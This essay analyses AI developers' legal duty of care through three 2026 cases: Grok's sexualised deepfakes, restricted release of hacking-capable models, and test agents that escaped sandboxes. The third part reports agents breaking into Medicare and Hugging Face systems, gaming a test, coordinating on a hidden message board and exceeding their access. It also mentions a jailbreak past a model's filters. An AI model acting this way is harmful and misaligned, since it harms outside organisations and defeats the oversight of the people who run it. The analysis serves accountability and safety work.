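Blocking was the quickest way to stop people using the tool. Malaysia's regulator had already written to X and xAI, and objected that the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting images after the event. The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days. All three countries restored access after the company promised or introduced safeguards. But a block also stops lawful uses of the chatbot, and it can't protect a Malaysian woman from a user in Texas who alters her photograph.

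It is hard to tell which government's pressure worked. X first restricted the tool before Indonesia blocked it. X then restricted it more broadly after the blocks and the start of the British investigation, on the same day that California announced an investigation. X acted before any regulator had finished investigating, probably because so many had started at once.

The slower investigations can establish what went wrong. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, including before significant changes to its service, and whether it removed such content quickly. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), the possible fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In an update on 14 October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties. It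 had also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, a fault X then corrected.

The British law has two important limits. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok service, because the Act covers only some uses of chatbots. The Act protects people in Britain but does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. If a user in Texas makes a sexual image of a woman in Leeds, X could comply by hiding it in Britain, and her relatives in Ireland could still see it.

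The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, as the Digital Services Act requires. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system closely related to it, so X's risk reports should have covered Grok. If companies could choose what to report, they could leave out their most dangerous feature. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the same law for other failings in December 2025, shortly before the surge (Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*).

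Canada was the first of these to reach a formal finding on care. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded that xAI had launched the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about harm to privacy, and that both companies had violated federal law. The test included whether a reasonable person would consider it appropriate for the companies to produce sexualised deepfakes. The lawyer Samra reads the finding as holding developers accountable for foreseeable misuse. But xAI accepted only some of the Commissioner's recommendations (BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*), and the Commissioner cannot fine it.

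In the United States, the developer's home country, the tool kept operating in January with limited government intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Three teenage victims from Tennessee sued in California in March, and another victim, the British member of parliament Jess Asato, sued in June for misuse of private information. Such claims could bring victims compensation, which none of the regulators has obtained for them.

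### Human rights due diligence

Most of these laws concern what X owed to people in one country. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to harm anywhere. Under these principles, which are not binding, every company should respect internationally recognised human rights, even where national law requires less.

A company should first adopt a public policy on human rights. It should then carry out due diligence, which for a company means a continuing process of finding and reducing the harm it may cause. The process has four steps:

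1. Assess actual and possible harm, and consult the people who may suffer it.
2. Act on what the assessment shows.
3. Track whether the action works.
4. Tell the public, and especially those affected, what the company is doing.

If the company has caused or contributed to harm, it should also help to put it right.

For xAI, the first step would have meant testing the editing tool on photographs of real people before 29 December, and asking groups that support abused women and children how people might misuse it. Testers would have known what to try from the requests of May 2025. The second step would have meant making Grok refuse to undress people, or delaying the launch until it refused. Tracking would have exposed any failure almost at once, since Grok's output rose about fourteenfold. X could have told the public in its risk reports what it was doing about Grok. Remedy would have included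 finding and deleting copies.

A company must do more if it contributed to the harm than if its product was merely linked to it. X emphasised the users' responsibility, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But xAI contributed to the harm even though users asked for the images, because Grok produced them on the company's servers and posted them from its own account. X's point would be fair if Grok were a photo editor running on the user's own computer.

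The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. The guidance adapts the OECD's existing process for business, which covers much the same steps and treats remedy as a sixth. It applies to suppliers of data and computing power, companies that develop and deploy AI systems, and companies that use them. This helps with products like Grok, where the developer, the platform and an app store can each reduce the risk. The guidance is voluntary too, but each participating government must maintain a contact point where victims can complain. The contact point can offer mediation but cannot order compensation.

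The UN human rights office's 2026 report on AI says states must regulate private companies throughout the AI supply chain, according to CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The report recommends impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in actual use, and says states should prohibit uses whose risks cannot be adequately reduced. It also says due diligence should address group-based and cumulative harm. This matters for Grok because thousands of bikini pictures can drive women off a public platform, even though a single one may look trivial to a moderator.

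### How severe the harm was

The Guiding Principles define severity by the gravity of the harm (scale), the number of people affected (scope), and the limits on restoring victims to their previous position (irremediability). A company that can't address every risk at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make irremediable.

The **scale** of the harm, meaning how grave it was, varied widely. A sexual image of a real child is a grave harm in any country. A picture of a woman in a swimsuit may mildly embarrass her, or it may expose her to threats from her family or the loss of her job. A developer cannot know which, so it has good reason to ask people who could be affected before launch instead of guessing at the average reaction.

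The number of victims is unknown, but even if each person appeared in 100 of the 1.8 million images in the lower estimate, there would be 18,000 victims. They lived in many countries and included ordinary users as well as celebrities.

Much of the harm was also hard to undo. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January. After X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it. Deleting the file helps, but it doesn't remove copies that people have saved.

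The images of children are severe on every factor, so safeguards against them should have been in place before launch. Non-consensual sexual images of adults also rank high, mainly because there were so many and they are hard to withdraw once shared. Removing such images quickly is a poor substitute for refusing to make them.

Severity is a useful measure of care because it does not depend on what the victim could claim in court. Under the American formula that compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, humiliation may carry little weight if a court would award little for it. But severity mainly helps a company decide what to do first. The company would still need targets for how many wrongful images a filter may let through and how many innocent requests it may refuse, and a regulator would have to judge whether those targets were acceptable.

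### Whose standard should apply

National laws differ little on the worst images. Almost every country forbids sexual images of children. Even the United States, which protects speech strongly, made it a crime in 2025 to publish intimate deepfakes of identifiable adults without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms there have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The laws differ on milder images. Canadian legislators amended a criminal bill this spring to cover "nearly nude" pictures but rejected wording that would have added other sexualised or humiliating ones. A European ban on AI "nudifier" systems took effect in early December 2026. It targets tools that make sexually explicit images of real people without their consent (Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*), so it may not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures.

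A developer could follow each country's law and restrict the tool only where its output is illegal. This respects voters' choices, and it works for some rules. For example, to protect children, SpaceXAI now stops people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with the separate Grok service. Adults elsewhere can reasonably live under a different rule. But when the harm falls on the person in the picture, this approach makes her protection depend on where the user is.

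Applying the strictest country's rules everywhere would protect her better, but it would let the most restrictive government control what everyone else can make. Musk accused Britain of wanting "any excuse" for censorship. Even if that was unfair to Britain, the worry is justified, because many governments would gladly call a mocking picture of a minister harmful. The risk is real for Grok, because one study identified more than 350 public figures in its images and about a third were politicians, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

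The best answer is a narrow minimum standard that applies everywhere. A developer should prevent its model from making sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults who have not consented. International human rights law protects free expression but allows necessary and proportionate limits to protect other people's rights, including privacy. Because the standard does not depend on anyone's opinions, a user could still have Grok show a minister dressed as a clown, or criticise her as harshly as they liked. Each country could add its own rules, which the developer would apply only there.

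Because Grok cannot easily verify consent, such a floor would make it refuse some adults who want sexual pictures of themselves, and perhaps some swimwear shops. They have other ways to get a picture, but a woman sexualised in someone else's picture has no equivalent way to avoid the harm. The boundary would also be difficult to draw. A rule against bikinis fails if Grok produces leotards instead, so the test should be whether the request sexualises a real person, whatever the clothing.

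The Guiding Principles support this arrangement. Under them, companies should obey the law wherever they operate, and look for ways to honour international human rights when national rules conflict with those rights. A developer that blocks users in one country from undressing real people in images could usually switch the same filter on everywhere at little extra cost. If it does not, it will struggle to show that it took reasonable care to protect people elsewhere.

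## Restricted release of models that can attack computer systems

xAI gave its image tool to everyone at once and restricted it only after the harm began. In 2026 two rival developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, did the opposite with models that can break into computers. They let selected organisations use the full capability first, to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Criminals had to wait, but so did most of the world's defenders.

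### What the tests found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) for the think tank Carnegie Europe, reports that the company withheld the model because it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Zero-day flaws are those the software's makers don't yet know about.

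Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own tests within six days. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The Institute also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

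Nobody was defending that network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say how it would do against good defences. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A power company reassured by the April result would have been relying on outdated evidence within about a month.

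OpenAI tied its decision to a threshold. On 1 September it announced that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
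- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can write attack code for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-day flaws during it. In further expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself.

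A threshold of this kind makes care begin before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards.

But OpenAI wrote the definition and decided when Astra met it. The definition is also based on well-protected systems, while the most likely victims are poorly protected. According to the British evidence, Mythos Preview could already attack weak networks in April. A developer should therefore warn outsiders at a lower capability level than the one at which it restricts a release.

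### How the developers released them

Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, among them suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and each new partner had to meet security requirements. The company chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), it declined to name the new partners, so outsiders can't check how it applied that test.

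On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra filters. These filters block dangerous requests and, to be safe, many harmless ones.

OpenAI relied more on checking who its users are. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, defenders verify their identity, and higher levels of verification give them more powerful features. By April the company was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. A security researcher in a country without large software companies has a better chance of getting access under this scheme than under Glasswing, though the top tier is by invitation.

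OpenAI planned a public version of Astra that refuses more requests. In the company's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring have to catch the rest. A small group of testers would get the advanced capabilities first, and other defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would at first hinder legitimate defensive work. It also has a commercial interest in who gets access, because it regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, Fortune (2026) reports.

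### Who got access and who waited

Britain gained more from early access than any other foreign government. The government sent an open letter to business leaders two days after its institute published the Mythos results, according to Tech Policy Press's *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic’s Mythos*.

The European Union's institutions waited much longer for access. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reported that the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had received briefings while, as far as it knew, no EU institution had access. Large American banks also started testing early. FOMO Daily relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic planned to give European banks access within days or weeks.

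In May, the White House was worried about wider sharing of Anthropic's cyber model Mythos, and Anthropic did not give the EU access. OpenAI had offered the EU its own cyber model a few days earlier. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, who warned that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power".

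After EU lobbying, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May, and they spent months negotiating its scope. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that in September ENISA could test Mythos 5 for defensive purposes, but not the newer version 5.1. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that ENISA also had access to Astra by then.

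Outside Europe, access followed American alliances. The Financial Times named 14 countries with organisations in the June expansion. TechCrunch, as quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, described them as friendly to the United States. They included Japan, India and South Korea, but none was in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said, however, that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many other countries.

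### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

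In *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, Constantin (2026) reports that some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, could still use the older preview version after the order, but ENISA could not.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal powers behind the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

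The department was using both powers more broadly than they had been used before. It had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had held in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Nobody had used the military intelligence rule to demand a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

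The government did not publish the letter, so most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the dispute. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and used it to identify several flaws and produce attack code for one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same attack code. AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, mentions another reported trigger, access for a South Korean telecoms company. SK Telecom denied having links to China.

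On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first, while foreign partners waited for further talks with Washington. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised earlier access to new models to the US government, but not to other governments.

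Allies and experts protested the order. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber specialists signed an open letter against it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Küsters objected in *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5* that users can jailbreak every leading model to some extent. Csernatoni and Pawlak, who wrote while the order was in force, concluded that a single state can abruptly change who may use such models, whatever the developer has decided.

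A home state needs the power to stop a dangerous release, and Anthropic itself accepts this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a process based in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. The June order's fault as a measure of care was that it sorted people by nationality, which is a weak indicator of who is likely to attack a hospital, and made no exception for foreigners who defend one. The order may also count against Washington in a later dispute, because a government whose letter took one model offline worldwide will find it hard to argue that it had no means of stopping the next.

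### What due care towards outsiders would involve

Restricting a model helps even people who have never heard of it, since a criminal who can't access Mythos can't use it to attack a hospital in any country. People without access also benefit from some of the security fixes that the model makes possible. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Nairobi gets the same update as one in Boston.

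Organizations excluded from a restricted release lose most when no partner with access to the model maintains their software, as with a twenty-year-old program custom-built for one water company. Updates also help only those who install them. Attackers can study an update to find the flaw it repairs, then look for machines that haven't been updated.

An organisation excluded from a restricted release would have little basis to sue the developer, since withholding a tool does not in itself injure anyone. Its claim is much stronger once the developer plans to release the capability widely, because that release increases the danger of attack. A careful developer would use the period of restricted access to reduce that danger for excluded organisations too.

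Early warning is the easiest measure. A developer can tell governments what a model will be able to do, and roughly when, without revealing any security flaws. The 2001 articles on prevention already describe such notice between states. Published tests also help governments that don't have access to the model. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, warned after OpenAI's announcement about Astra that the usual timetable for repairs might be too slow.

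Repairing flaws before release takes more work. OpenAI said it was reporting the two flaws from its benchmark test to the software's maintainers. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Anthropic lets its partners share findings with outsiders such as regulators and the maintainers of free software. But Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. A volunteer who maintains a program at weekends can make little use of ten thousand reports. Care therefore includes paying for some of the repairs, and delaying general release until fixes for the most serious flaws have reached users. The developer could not wait until every fix was installed, because some owners never update their systems.

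Access should depend on need rather than nationality. Anthropic's focus on the damage an attack could do is a good start, but the number of people affected can be a misleading measure of need. For most of the June partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A country of five million could lose its entire power supply without coming near that figure. A fairer test would also include the share of a population that depends on the system and whether its owner has any other good defence.

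Csernatoni and Pawlak expect utilities, hospitals, municipalities and small infrastructure operators to be the most vulnerable, because they have the fewest resources. Many of them could not meet a developer's security requirements for holding the model, but a national emergency team or a trusted software supplier could run it on their systems and give them the results.

### The case for keeping outsiders out

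Every organisation with access is another place the capability can leak from. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. A list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous, even if the person who has it has never used the model.

*Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from the think tank CEPA, applies this argument to the European Union. If testing a model there can lead to broad public disclosure, leaving Europe out may have been rational. CEPA wants a restricted route for testing such models and a secure place to do it. The European Commission's test facilities are due to be ready by the end of 2026. The risk of disclosure is a fair reason to delay a regulator's access, but a weaker reason to exclude a power company, which has no duty to publish what it finds. It also does not explain why the British institute,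 which is outside the EU's rules, reportedly also lacked Mythos 5.1.

The national security argument is strongest when applied to particular organisations. A government may reasonably refuse access to a company with ties to a hostile intelligence service, and may want its own hospitals protected first. Neither reason justifies restricting all foreigners equally, whether they are Canadian engineers or Russian spies.

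The US government also has a conflict of interest in restricting access. The US National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos for offensive operations by June, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. A state that attacks foreign networks can benefit if their flaws stay unfixed. An excluded government can't tell whether the US is withholding a model to keep it from criminals or to keep an advantage, which is a good reason to publish the criteria for access.

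Others argue that restriction achieves little because equivalent models soon follow. Just Security points out that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by training on those models' output. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concludes that restricting access does more harm than good in the long run, because countries that fear losing access may turn to Chinese suppliers.

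In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz accepts that a Chinese open model was close behind, but thinks it is a dangerous mistake to assume that a few months don't matter. He is right that they matter for defence, because defenders need time to find and close every flaw that an attacker could use, and one is enough for an attack.

How much the delay helps a defender depends on when the defender gets access. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. On that forecast, JPMorganChase, which was in the first group to get access, had roughly 8 to 14 months to prepare, and ENISA had 3 to 9. A water company that never got access had only the weaker public models, which can find some of the same flaws, and any warnings or repairs that others passed on.

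## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

Restricting who may use a finished model does not prevent harm by a model that its developer is still training or testing. In 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI were choosing which outsiders could use their best hacking models, agents that the two companies were running themselves broke into other organisations' computers. No customer or criminal had told the agents to do this, so only the developers' care is in question.

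### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The company trains its models on many such questions so that they learn to find and interpret published figures. The agent ran on an experimental model, for internal use only, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products.

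Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare site and found a flaw that let it in. It ran commands on the server, copied internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files, according to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the site doesn't hold individual records.

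OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing old test runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. In the e-mail, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the e-mail might have seen no need to change its passwords.

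OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, and acknowledged that its models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". On 6 October Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

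OpenAI's statement at first covered four Australian sites, but Information Age gives "at least five". The counts differ because OpenAI later added a fire history service, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. The agents' actions varied a good deal.

- **Medicare statistics:** an agent broke in, as described above.
- **Victoria's health department:** agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results.
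- **New South Wales crime statistics:** an agent used credentials that the public mapping tool gives to any browser, and received settings and logs.
- **New South Wales national parks:** an agent used specially written queries to infer details of the fire history database that were not meant to be public.
- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare:** agents downloaded apparently public figures, and their attempts to get past access controls failed.

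So five is the better count of sites where agents overstepped or tried to, but only the Medicare case is clearly a break-in. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian data should have been accessible.

The worldwide figures also measure different things. In September researchers counted at least 12 websites that the agents had reached, beyond those already known (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, some less serious than a break-in.

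### Hugging Face and the other companies

The July attack on Hugging Face was far more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that included 198 none of its models had ever solved. It had switched off safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents got out of the test environment by exploiting flaws in an internal service that could fetch software from the internet, and then searched outside for answers.

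The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have some. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

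OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking. They had read online that the test would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents used a hidden message board to work together. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reports. The analysis therefore doesn't cover the warnings in May and June or the Medicare break-in. Most of the evidence about those events comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge them.

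Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Meta and British government researchers also disclosed that models had tried to cheat in tests of their hacking ability, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). AFP reports in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* that Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login details.

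### What OpenAI could have foreseen

A court has to judge care by what a developer knew, or should have known, when it acted. The dates below, except for the Medicare entry, come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What staff did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to get online through the internal service and failed | No response reported |
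| 13 May | One with permitted internet access used a stranger's exposed login token on Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the internal service; others wrote to Hugging Face with six exposed tokens | Around then, a team noticed some forbidden internet access |
| 18 June | One broke into the Medicare site | Nothing until August |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test run on |
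| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the internal service | Responders took it offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No investigation of the agents until 19 July |

Under negligence law, only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so it doesn't matter that nobody could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would lead to a break-in at Medicare. By mid-June one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the internet without permission, but this was only loosely similar to the Medicare case, because that agent was apparently allowed to look things up online. The misuse of other people's tokens in May was a much closer warning, but OpenAI has not shown that anyone noticed it at the time.

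The claim over Medicare therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI should have been looking for. The company says it has studied reward hacking, which is cheating to earn a better score, for years. It also ran its agents billions of times. Even if only one run in ten million went badly wrong, there would be hundreds of incidents, so a careful developer would expect some and look for them.

OpenAI has much less excuse for what happened at Hugging Face. Before the tests resumed on 7 July, its staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. The company concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The appeal to hindsight may be fair for May, but responders had the alerts of 27 June and 5 July to act on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the same report that the company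 missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Gravity, control and cost

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare breach "relatively minor" but also unacceptable. Both descriptions are fair. The damage seems to have been small, which would limit any compensation, but the standard of care depends on what might have happened. An agent that can run commands and write files on a government server might have disabled it by accident. At Hugging Face, the agents gained enough control to do serious damage, though OpenAI reports that they took only limited internal data.

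OpenAI had more control over these events than a developer has over misuse by a customer, because it chose the model, the question, the tools, the safeguards and the network. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that anyone could "easily" have stopped the attacks, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). He is right about the hacking tests, which were meant to run without the internet, but his advice suits the Medicare agent less well, because a model can't learn to research public statistics without seeing websites. OpenAI could have given that agent saved copies of websites, or let it read pages but not send commands to them.

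OpenAI could have taken other precautions with tools it already had, and American courts would weigh the burden of those precautions against the harm they could be expected to prevent. When OpenAI later reran the hacking tests with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself.

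A developer has a good reason to leave some safeguards out of a hacking test, because it can't find out how dangerous a model is if filters make the model refuse. But that reason doesn't justify leaving out a reviewer that stops attacks on outsiders, and it doesn't apply to a question about skin medicines.

Neglecting to monitor the agents was also expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day, or around $15 million a month, to search about 50 petabytes of records for incidents. Monitoring the agents as they worked might have cost as much, but it could have stopped some of the attacks.

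### The duty to monitor

In June, OpenAI's automated monitoring of its models' reasoning covered mainly its internal coding agents, not research tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used this kind of monitoring before. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company halted an earlier internal model because monitoring during a limited internal release showed it taking actions that users had not authorised.

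What monitoring finds also has to reach somebody who can act on it. The leaders handling the July incident didn't know that a team had seen forbidden internet access in May. Their not knowing doesn't help OpenAI much in court, because courts often treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company. A rule that rewarded a company for failing to pass on warnings would also be a poor one.

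A reasonable standard would require developers to monitor any agent that can reach outside systems for as long as it is running, and to give whoever receives a serious alert the power to stop the run. The responders on 27 June had an alert and a correct explanation of it, yet they let the test continue. If staff can't rule out an escape, they should stop the run before investigating, because a false alarm delays a test by only a few hours, while an escape can harm people who never agreed to take part.

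### The duty to give notice

OpenAI told Hugging Face within hours of connecting the attack to its agents. It didn't tell Services Australia until 29 days after the security team had documented the breach, and 83 days after the breach itself. The company said it had been validating and investigating the facts. Some checking is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But a developer can send an early warning and state what it doesn't yet know, and Kwon accepted that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

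OpenAI had also signed the European code of practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The code may not cover a model under test or a breach as small as this one, but it shows that developers thought much faster notice was feasible.

OpenAI sent the e-mail late and to a poorly chosen address. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, so its staff took almost 36 hours to begin dealing with the message. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI could have contacted the government's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which had published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July. In the e-mail, OpenAI also described the matter as a "security vulnerability" in the website, much as an outside researcher would report a bug, although its own agent had exploited the vulnerability.

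Prompt notice matters because victims often have no other way to find out. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. Until victims are told, they can't repair the flaw or change stolen passwords, and they may delete the logs that would show what happened.

*When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026) finds no settled answer to whether a developer must notify people after its AI breaches someone else's systems. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* supports a duty to notify by analogy. A person who realises that he has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if he was not at fault when he created the risk. Copied files are not physical harm, so a court would have to extend the rule.

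Once a developer has good reason to believe that its agent entered an organisation's systems, it should tell that organisation and the national cyber agency within a few days. It should correct its account as it learns more, especially if it has wrongly said that no credentials were taken.

OpenAI's treatment of another case shows why the duty can't depend on how a company labels an incident. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. SiliconANGLE explains that the company had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, which called for disclosure, but the wiki takeover as another example of misalignment, meaning behaviour its makers did not intend, although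 this distinction made no difference to the wiki's owner.

### Whether shared mistakes make a custom

If several leading developers made similar mistakes within a few months, one of them could argue that it was as careful as its competitors, but that defence failed for the owner of the tugs without radios.

The argument is also wrong about what the developers had in common. A custom is something people in a trade do on purpose, and OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to isolate their hacking tests. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the barrier, and Anthropic's tests were configured wrongly. If anything, isolation was the custom, and both companies fell short of it. Similar failures across the industry are better evidence of a foreseeable danger of escape than of a custom, at least for tests run after July.

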